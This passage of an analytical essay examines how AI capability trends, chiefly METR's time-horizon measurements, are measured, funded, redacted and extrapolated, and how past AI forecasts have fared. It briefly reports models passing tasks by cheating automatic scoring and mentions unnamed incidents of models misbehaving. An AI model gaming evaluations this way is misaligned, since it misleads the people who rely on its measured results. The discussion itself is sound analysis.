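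The parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. A simplified calculation shows why it matters so much. Suppose the 80% horizon was four hours in November 2026 and the next doubling takes about 3.6 months. Nine doublings bring it to roughly a working year:

| Each doubling takes | Working month at 50% success | Working year at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
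| 20% less time than the last | July 2027 | March 2028 |
| The same time | September 2027 | August 2029 |
| 20% more time than the last | October 2027 | February 2033 |

The same range of assumptions moves the first date by three months and the second by almost five years.

The forecaster also has to choose the horizon at which an AI counts as an Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change and a shorter estimate of the current doubling time helped move his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted that any finite horizon would be the right requirement. They added two other ways of setting the milestone, based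 on how much AI speeds up software engineers and on revenue.

METR's assessment then changed the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) much more. If AI caused 80% of a twofold acceleration, its own contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. With METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 instead of 2, AI's contribution would be only about 1.3. All of them now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

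### Whether this is still induction

Forecasters can extrapolate from past data to predict that Anthropic's faster rate will last another few months. To predict that the rate will keep rising, they also need a rule for how it will change, and one or two changes of slope are too few to derive one from. That rule has to come from a theory about labour, compute and the difficulty of finding ideas.

It's also hard to tell from the record which part of the theory is right. The AI Futures parameter describes how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes, while AI research changes how fast effective compute grows. Either could make the trend on METR's chart curve upwards. To separate the two effects, a company would need to record how its labour, experiment compute and algorithms changed over the same period. Anthropic has much of this information, so it could in principle test the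 theory, but outsiders mostly couldn't.

Once AI does much of the research, extending a straight line also depends on a theoretical assumption. In the equation above, growth stays constant only if *ac* equals *b*, that is, if AI's growing contribution exactly cancels the growing difficulty of the work. There is no particular reason to expect this. For now, METR's findings support the direction of Yudkowsky's "weak" prediction of 2008, but they leave the amount of acceleration very uncertain.

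A straight line is still a good approximation over short periods, because a moderate imbalance takes time to show. With *f* at 0.25, the horizon would be about 106 hours after six months, compared with 86 without feedback, a difference too small to distinguish from measurement error. After a year, the horizons would be about 850 and 270 hours, both longer than a working month. METR might be able to tell them apart if it had long enough tasks.

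## Asking who measured the trend and what they decided

Outside readers cannot see the best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, because Anthropic removed it from METR's published assessment. They have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement. A handful of organisations produce most curves of AI progress, so readers face a milder version of the same decision with every curve.

### Who pays and who gets access

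METR and Epoch AI are nonprofits. Artificial Analysis is a company that combines benchmark results into an index. The Arena leaderboard, formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by the votes of people who pick the better of two anonymous answers to their own question. Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly report that mostly compiles other groups' figures, including Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities.

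| Organisation | Main sources of money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Free use of companies' models, sometimes before release |
| Epoch AI | Grants and commissions, some from AI companies | Mostly public models |
| Artificial Analysis | Subscriptions and services sold to businesses | Mostly public models |
| Arena | Venture capital and evaluation services | Developers submit models, including unreleased ones |
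| AI Index | Stanford and sponsors, which have included Google and OpenAI | Relies on others' tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Voluntary agreements with companies |

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its supporters include foundations, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months in 2026. However, AI companies let METR use their models extensively for free, for research as well as evaluations. One time-horizon measurement takes about a thousand runs, so this free access saves METR significant money, and a company could withdraw it.

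The field is also small, so when METR and Epoch AI agree, it may be partly because they share assumptions. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who is on METR's staff, helped write the paper behind Epoch AI's capabilities index. Two of that paper's other authors worked at Google DeepMind.

### Decisions that come before the line

METR doesn't measure every model. At one point in 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR says it has limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations that people use to assess the risks of autonomous AI.

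A trend that follows only the record holders is also biased upward, because lucky measurement errors help models set records. Suppose ten models have the same true horizon, and METR measures each with an independent error of about half a doubling. The highest of the ten measurements will be, on average, about 0.77 doublings above the truth, which is almost three months of progress at the current rate. With only two models, the bias is about one month. If METR tested the same number of models every year, the bias would raise the whole line without changing its slope, but testing more models each year would make the line steeper.

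Before the main test, METR chooses a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, by trying options on a small set of practice tasks. A better scaffold can raise a model's horizon without changing the model. After the test, reviewers look for attempts that passed automatic scoring by cheating. If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks of a certain length and reviewers reject 12 of the passes, its success rate falls to 48%, and its 50% horizon drops below that length. In follow-up work, METR also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than under automatic scoring.

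An index also depends on which tests its makers choose to include. When Artificial Analysis replaced several of its component tests in January 2026, the top score fell from the low 70s to about 50, although no model had got worse. A chart joining the old scores to the new ones would wrongly show a sharp decline in capability.

People dispute how much of METR's exponential comes from such choices. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from December 2025, argues that the straight line on the logarithmic chart follows almost automatically from the type of curve METR fits to each model's results. A METR employee replied in the comments with a different type of curve that still gave an exponential. The employee attributed this to METR's tasks being spread roughly evenly over a logarithmic scale of length while models' raw scores on them rise at a steady rate. So the selection of tasks probably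 matters more than the curve. Nguyen and Fithian add that METR doesn't use release dates to calculate a model's horizon, so the growth over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

### The people behind the human times

In Transformer, Nathan Witkin criticizes how METR measured human performance. METR recruited testers for its main task set mostly through its employees' professional networks. About 140 engineers made 563 attempts, and the original time-horizon paper used 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks, about three per task.

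Having few testers is the smaller problem. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that individual times typically differ by a factor of 2.3, in which case an average of three is typically off by a factor of about 1.6. These errors mostly cancel out over 97 tasks. ErnestScribbler found that including this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, though Witkin had expected the uncertainty to be enormous.

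Hiring more testers doesn't remove a bias they all share, and the direction of that bias isn't obvious. Most of METR's testers went to leading universities, which may make them faster than ordinary engineers, but they were new to the code. On a few problems from METR's own software, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the outside testers. An employer who compares AI with an experienced insider should therefore shorten the horizon a great deal. Dividing it by 5 to 18 delays the working-month date by 8 to 15 months, from September 2027 to between May and December 2028.

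Witkin also objects, less convincingly, that METR paid testers by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. METR also paid bonuses for success and speed. Successful testers received half the hourly rate times the average time on the task, and the fastest tester received a further bonus of the full rate times that average. On a task that takes four hours on average, at $100 an hour, finishing an hour sooner costs a tester $100, but being fastest earns an extra $400. Only about three testers succeeded on each task, so many had a fair chance of winning the speed bonus.

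METR had not commented when Transformer published the article. It already advises readers to think of the testers as new hires, which addresses the complaint about their expertise but not the one about how METR recruited them. METR could still time a different pool of engineers on a sample of the same tasks, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph can't be saved. The doubling time would lengthen only if the measured times fell by a larger proportion for long tasks than for short ones, as Witkin expects.

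### Companies that pay for a test or choose their entry

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December, the same day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about OpenAI's role.

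Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, admitted that the organization should have insisted on being more open. He said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI then set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10%. OpenAI had released a different version of the model and Epoch AI had changed the problem set, so the result doesn't prove cheating.

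The set-aside problems are a better check, since a model trained on the other solutions should do worse on these. But 50 problems are only enough to detect a large effect. If a model's true success rate is 40%, chance alone will often move its score on 50 problems by seven percentage points, and sometimes by 14.

Arena's trouble came from letting developers choose which of their own results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 versions from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each have a random scoring error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead on Arena's scale means winning only about 53% of comparisons, but it can move a model up several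 places when the top scores are close.

They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from Arena's users, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Companies can train on such data to please Arena's voters. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

Arena replied that any developer could test models privately, that it had published this policy a year earlier, and that new votes after a release correct a lucky score. The last point answers the 20-point example well, but only if the public model is the one that developers tested. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which ranked second, but released a different version for download. The downloadable version later ranked far lower, and Arena tightened its rules.

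### What Anthropic could remove

Anthropic's arrangements with METR changed during the autumn of 2026. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to stop METR from publishing the review or to redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of method in response to Anthropic's comments.

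For the November assessment of AI research, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR published its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

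Anthropic said the cuts were meant to avoid helping other developers move faster. They still distort the public record, even if the aim wasn't to hide bad news, because the details that would explain why research sped up are the ones a rival would most want to copy. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

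One reason to trust METR here is that in May it publicly judged that an earlier Anthropic report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey (METR, 2026). But trust in an evaluator is a poor substitute for evidence. In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Six weeks later, Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years, without having seen the unredacted version either.

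A House of Commons committee has asked to see the redacted parts. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide them but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

### A safety threshold set on a slope

METR's curves now reach people who have never read about its methods. Nguyen and Fithian note that the New York Times has called METR an informal umpire of AI, and that the time-horizon chart helped inspire the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders to call for a slowdown. METR's findings tend to lose their qualifications as they spread. According to AP's (2026) summary, the November assessment found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before. METR's finding was about well-specified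 tasks and came with a wide range.

Companies and governments also attach rules to measured quantities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold applies to an amount of compute rather than a trend, and a developer can tell fairly easily whether a model has passed it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, sets a threshold for the rate of AI progress. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if its AI is improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Whether progress counts as twice as fast depends heavily on the baseline. On Epoch AI's index, the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, so a policy that used the earlier rate as its baseline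 would have seen progress come close to doubling without any help from AI in the research.

A change of slope in Anthropic's index would take months to show up, as it would with the time horizon. dprkay estimates that the index has recently risen about 29 points a year, which would mean roughly 15 a year before the acceleration. Three months after a sudden doubling of the slope, the index would be only about 3.5 points above its old path. Two versions of what dprkay takes to be the same underlying model differed by about half that much.

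Anthropic's own estimates show how much wording can matter near such a threshold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

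In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. They could disagree about this without disagreeing much about the facts, because METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Such a law would have to specify an index, a baseline and who does the measuring.

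### Trends that fulfil themselves

Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that became a plan. In the 1990s the US Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing roadmaps that set out what each generation of chips would need and when. Makers of lenses, silicon and design software could prepare for the same date. Gordon Moore called the law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, since every company believed it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. Later in the decade, companies trying to beat the roadmap shortened the gap between generations from three years to about two. So a target can change a trend's slope as well as keep the trend going.

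AI's curves may work in a similar way. Investors who expect them to continue pay for more chips, which help produce the next point on the curve. A trend like this is more likely to continue while people believe in it, but it could break suddenly if they stop. Steady past growth would give little warning of a break, because investors' confidence rests on that same growth.

Benchmarks can also lead developers to train for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data had just 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range of the best models' horizons for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but none of the six lasting two to four, so its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes. METR had published descriptions of the tasks' topics, many of which were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems. A company that trained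 heavily on those topics could have raised its model's estimated horizon a lot with one or two extra successes. The post doesn't accuse anyone of doing this deliberately, since companies had commercial reasons to work on the same skills.

A model can follow METR's curve by getting better at METR's kind of task and little else, whereas a chip that follows the roadmap has more transistors. The best way to tell whether a model has improved this narrowly is to test it on new tasks in other subjects.

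An alarming trend can also lead people to slow AI development, which would make the forecast wrong. According to Cotra, by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. If governments respond to the trends by demanding more of this, growth may slow for a reason that doesn't appear in data on chips or algorithms.

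### What open data can repair

METR publishes its analysis code and raw results, which allowed Nguyen and Fithian, and separately ErnestScribbler, to reanalyze the results. Nguyen and Fithian started from a method that METR had tried first, and ErnestScribbler used AI to write nearly all the code.

Open data also helps to correct critics quickly, whereas an argument about redacted evidence could go on for years. *How to game the METR plot* suggested that the link between task length and success looked strong only because of tasks that take people less than a minute. A commenter removed those tasks and recalculated. Each doubling of length still lowered the average success rate by about 7.6 percentage points, compared with 7.2 before, although length now explained 51% of the variation instead of 83%. Another commenter, who had helped build the task set, explained that METR had added the short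 tasks to cover a wider range.

Reanalysis can't recover information missing from the files, such as results for models that METR didn't test or the skill of the people who attempted each task. But publishing everything would let companies train on the tasks. A reasonable compromise is to keep the tasks private but release the result of every attempt, an anonymous identifier for each human tester and a list of the models tested.

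### Questions to ask about a published curve

A reader who wants to rely on a curve should ask:

1. Who paid for the test, and could a company being measured see the answers, choose which result to publish or remove evidence?
2. What rule decides which models appear, and did the organisation set it before seeing their scores?
3. Have the tasks, scoring or software around the models changed along the line, and did anyone test old models again under the new conditions?
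4. Who supplied any human times or judgements, and would a different group have changed the slope or only the level?
5. Has someone independent redone the analysis, and which of its inputs did they have to take on trust?
6. Do developers, investors or regulators have a reason to aim at the number?

The answers matter only as far as they would change the reader's forecast. Someone planning for AI that can do a month of software work should focus more on the fourth question than on METR's donors, because comparing AI with experienced insiders can move the forecast date by more than a year. Someone deciding whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold should start with the first question.

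## Comparing the record of both methods and combining them

A forecaster can ask all of these questions about a curve and still extend it wrongly. Some predictions about AI with specific dates are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Forecasts from AI's own trends

In "AI and Compute", which OpenAI published in 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. They wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend wouldn't continue in the short term, but they didn't promise that it would last. At that rate, compute would grow 11.5-fold a year, or about 200,000-fold in five years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites Epoch AI data showing that compute grew 3.6-fold a year between 2020 and 2025, or about 600-fold in five years. Epoch AI's rate for frontier language models, fivefold a year, gives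 about 3,000-fold in five years, still far below 200,000-fold.

A forecaster could have seen the problem in 2018 by calculating the cost. If chips gave 40% more computation per dollar each year, spending on the largest training run had to grow about eightfold a year for the trend to continue. At that rate, a $10 million run in 2018 would have led to one costing over $300 billion in 2023.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, erred in the other direction. Its seven-month doubling time implied only about seven hours by November 2026, while the measured figure was 27. Newsroom America describes the original plot as showing a doubling every four months, which was roughly the rate among the newest models of the time. Extending that rate from an hour in March 2025 gives 32 hours. The data could therefore have produced a good forecast, but only by fitting the trend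 to the newest models and leaving out most of the data.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, but she abandoned that forecast within weeks. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. She had better evidence for this than a single noisy estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

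METR's November figure is far below that guess, although Cotra had warned that METR might struggle to measure such long horizons. On the evidence so far, she would have done better to keep her January forecast.

Cotra also made ten predictions about particular feats, five that she thought 80% likely by the end of the year and five that she thought 20% likely. She scored them that August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had managed about three of the likely feats, including finishing a Pokémon game, and arguably one of the unlikely ones, writing a publishable mathematics paper. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Her probabilities implied about four likely feats and one unlikely one by the end of December, so the count was already close with four months left. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster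 than she had expected.

### A scenario ahead and behind

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, combined measured trends with a theory of how AI would speed up its own development. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantities such as benchmark scores, revenue and compute were moving at about 65% of the predicted speed. Because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, the group averaged within each category first. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%.

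The scenario overestimated progress in coding and underestimated revenue. It predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a wider group of forecasters also overestimated SWE-bench scores and predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies earned.

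By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. They judged one mid-2026 prediction clearly wrong because the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects into one.

A single figure for pace can mislead, and the time horizon is an example. In February 2026 the horizon at 80% success was almost exactly on a central trajectory from the group's 2025 model, though well below the line on the graph they first shared, which contained an error. The same trajectory reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. If the best models of November had an 80% horizon of 2.6 to 5 hours, as the ratios for earlier models suggest, the trajectory was 24 to 46 times too high. Because the trajectory bends upwards, a forecast can look right for a year and then miss by a wide margin. Naam finds a gap of more than a hundredfold between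 the scenario and work inside OpenAI and Google.

Research speed, however, may be about five months ahead if METR's findings at Anthropic are right. Less than three months before those findings, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model gave less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

Another well-known trend forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. It was a prediction about companies and governments, and could not have been derived from compute trends.

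### A trend joined to a brain

Cotra's biological anchors model based its growth rates on AI's record and its target on the brain. According to Astral Codex Ten, it gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Few forecasters now think a median in the 2050s is plausible.

Scott Alexander's review attributes most of the error to one trend, algorithmic efficiency. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was roughly right about spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient a year, and they became three times as efficient a year.

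Suppose AGI needs 10^12 times the effective compute of 2020. Reaching that level would take about 22 years if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithms shortens the 22 years to 13, so that figure accounts for nearly all of the difference. Cotra's actual model was more complicated, with growth that slowed over time, but the effect is similar.

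Cotra had based the number mainly on a 2020 study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers couldn't test their ideas on one directly. But AlexNet's performance was an old and easy target by 2019, and algorithms improve much faster where there is more left to discover. The measurements were good, but it was a mistake to treat progress on an easy task as equivalent to progress at the frontier.

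Nobody can yet judge how well the comparison with the brain predicts AI. Cotra estimated that machine learning was a few hundred times less efficient than the brain, partly by looking at how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that those comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, even though an estimate of how good algorithms are should change when the algorithms do.

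In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Yudkowsky attacked the use of biology to predict when AGI will arrive. He joked that since the brain runs on about 20 watts, AGI might arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He meant that a machine that works differently from the brain may use a completely different amount of the same resource. Alexander's summary, *Bio Anchors*, highlights another of his arguments, that a paradigm shift was more likely than decades of gradual progress and would bring AGI sooner.

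Yudkowsky was right that the dates were too late. His reason looks weaker, since developers made most of the progress since 2020 by scaling up deep learning. Alexander defends him by taking him to mean that AGI would come early if deep learning worked quickly, and that if it didn't, people would find something else before 2050.

A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance, and that if she had used a better estimate of algorithmic progress, she would have changed something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that only one suitable study had existed. The reader answered that Cotra later shortened her forecast through several other changes, so she could have adjusted those earlier. Nobody can settle this now, but forecasters can reduce the risk of such bias by choosing their inputs before seeing the resulting date,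 which Lifland's group says it mostly did in August.

### Forecasts from other domains

In a 2008 article, Hanson calculated that if the next economic transition resembled the arrivals of farming and industry, growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold. An economy that doubles every 15 years would then double every three weeks to three months. Nothing like this has happened, but Hanson didn't give a near date for it, so the prediction hasn't failed.

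*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) describes a more checkable forecast that Hanson made in 2012 by a different method. He asked AI experts how far the field had moved towards human-level ability in 20 years, and extended their answers to get a wait of a century or longer. If an expert thought that AI had covered a tenth of the distance, for example, steady progress would take another 180 years. AGI hasn't arrived, so the forecast could still prove right, but it looks very bad. Although Hanson is the best-known defender of predicting AI from other domains, he based this forecast on AI's own record.

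In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the modern case for predicting AI by analogy with other domains. They compare AI with technologies such as electricity and expect its largest economic effects to take decades, because firms have to reorganize before they benefit. METR's November results didn't surprise Kapoor, who told reporters he had expected models to fall short on open-ended tasks. The results are consistent with his view, but also with the view that models' abilities on open-ended tasks are a year or two behind their other abilities.

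Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim can hardly be disproved before the 2030s, but they also made two predictions that people can check sooner. They expect that AI won't clearly beat trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Neither prediction had clearly failed by December 2026.

### The Olympiad bet

In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects fairly smooth progress, argued with Yudkowsky about how predictable AI is. They found one event to which they gave different probabilities, an AI winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Christiano gave it an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the IMOs from 2022 to 2025.

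*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. The terms in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* allowed no partial credit, so gold required complete solutions to five of the six problems, which is exactly how many each company's model solved.

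Both models failed on problem 6, the hardest. DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved problem 6 in 2024, when only five contestants did, but that didn't count because under Christiano's rule, problem 3 was the hardest whenever it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as they were that year. AlphaProof couldn't solve problem 3. So the event Christiano had given a 4% chance didn't happen by the deadline. A year later, several AI systems got perfect scores.

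Yudkowsky won the bet on whether AI would win gold, but the result is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Both thought gold unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it twice Christiano's probability, so the result favours him by two to one. A miss would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, the percentages they gave to that outcome. The bet also does little to test extrapolation against analogy, because Christiano reached his final figure after looking up old questions and medal thresholds, which is mostly a way of judging how hard the task is.

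### Why the record cannot rank the methods

| Forecast | Mainly based on | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "AI and Compute", 3.4-month doubling | AI's own trend | Far too fast |
| METR's seven-month line | AI's own trend | Too slow |
| Cotra, 24-hour horizon | AI's own trend | Close |
| Cotra, horizon over 100 hours | Trend and recent feats | Too high so far |
| *AI 2027* | Trends and a theory of feedback | Mostly too fast, but too slow on research speed |
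| Biological anchors | Trends and the brain | Too slow |
| Hanson's growth transitions | Economic history | Too early to score |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Earlier technologies | Mostly too early to score |

Forecasts from trends have a worse record partly because they can be checked sooner. Extending a curve gives a number for next year, while a comparison with electricity gives a vague date decades away, so nobody can show that the comparison was wrong until then.

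The forecasts aren't independent either. Since 2020, AI has mostly progressed faster than people expected, so anyone inclined to expect fast progress has looked accurate, whatever their method. If investment collapsed next year, the ranking could reverse without anyone's reasoning becoming better or worse.

Even a fair sample would have to be large. If one method is right 60% of the time and another 50%, it takes nearly 400 independent forecasts from each to show the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. The State of AI Report, an annual review of AI, has one of the longest public records, with 69 graded forecasts made since 2018. By its own count, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. Many of these forecasts concern business or politics. Sarma and colleagues also call the lack of resolved forecasts a basic weakness of the field.

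Forecasters also often score their own predictions. Cotra had two AI models do much of her scoring, but they gave different answers on whether an AI had already organised a child's birthday party, and she made the final decision herself. Her openness about this is useful, but the case shows how much a vaguely worded prediction leaves to the scorer's judgment.

### Starting from the difficulty of the task

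Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, recommends a third approach. He accepts that extrapolation is often better for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that AI can't do at all, he would estimate their difficulty and the resources they need.

Erdil mainly criticizes forecasts that treat future AI as a better version of today's. In 2013, Frey and Osborne assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency, but deep learning removed that requirement. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. He took the 20% of tasks exposed to language models, assumed 23% of those would be worth automating, and multiplied by a modest cost saving. Erdil thinks this estimate is fair for "LLMs, but better" but poor for systems that gain new abilities.

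He uses the human brain to estimate what is sufficient for human-level ability. The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a person reaches 30 in about a billion seconds, so 10^24 FLOP of training should be enough. Companies passed that figure around 2023. On most tasks they also have at least as much data as a person sees, but they still lack an algorithm as good as the brain's.

Erdil estimates that finding such an algorithm takes at most 10^45 FLOP, an upper limit on the useful computation evolution could have performed. He guesses that companies had used up to 10^30 FLOP by 2025 and that the total would grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the search is equally likely to succeed at each order of magnitude between 10^30 and 10^45, the chance of success by 2030 is 3 in 15, or 20%. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, but argues that the true figure should be well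 above that because companies can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computing.

This is still an argument from another domain, but it assumes less than most analogies do. It uses the brain only as evidence that a certain amount is enough, whereas a comparison with electricity assumes that AI will follow the same course. The weak step is giving each order of magnitude the same chance, which reflects ignorance about the search rather than evidence about it.

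The approach can be applied to a month of software work, or 167 hours, during which a brain performs about 6 × 10^20 operations. At Cotra's rough figure of 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token for a frontier model, the same computation produces 1.5 billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, these would cost $15,000, roughly what a company might pay a skilled engineer for a month. Raw computing is therefore not an obstacle. Training may be, because a model gets only one success-or-failure result from a month-long task, but 167 results from the same effort spent on one-hour tasks. Developers can reduce this problem by scoring intermediate steps. The estimate suggests that month-long software work is feasible for AI, but it doesn't give a date.

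Reasoning from difficulty can also lead to the opposite answer. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) predicted that by the end of 2027 people would broadly accept that LLMs were levelling off. He argued that new ideas require a deep search through many possibilities, and that LLMs are badly built for it. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps before producing each token, and it then loses most of its intermediate work. He thought written-out reasoning helps, but compared it to having your memory wiped every ten seconds except for one word.

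Lunt's deadline is a year away, and some of his predictions look right so far, including that AI would stay on task much longer without supervision. He also expected no meaningful self-improvement and no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident, but by August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. Erdil had expected scientific reasoning to be easier for AI than many economists assumed, because evolution hasn't given people a highly efficient algorithm for it. Both men looked at what a task demands, but Lunt seems to have underestimated how much a model could do by writing its reasoning down.

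### The chance of a working month by the end of 2027

A forecaster can combine these methods by listing what might happen to the trend, giving each possibility a weight, and estimating the chance of a 167-hour horizon in each case. The weights and chances below are illustrative judgements.

| METR's trend | Weight | Central horizon at the end of 2027 | Chance of reaching 167 hours | Contribution |
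|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling about every 3.6 months | 60% | 350 hours | 85% | 51% |
| Returns to doubling every seven months | 25% | 100 hours | 15% | 4% |
| Breaks, with little further growth | 15% | 30 hours | 2% | Under 1% |

The total is about 55%.

The recent slope gets the largest weight because it has continued despite several predictions that it would slow. The second row represents the argument in *METR Time Horizons* that the boost from reinforcement learning will run out. The third row covers a financial crash, a shortage of chips, a deliberate pause or a technical limit. Gott's rule, applied to the age of the trend, gives a 14% to 30% chance of some change of slope by the end of 2027, so assigning 40% to the two slower cases is fairly cautious.

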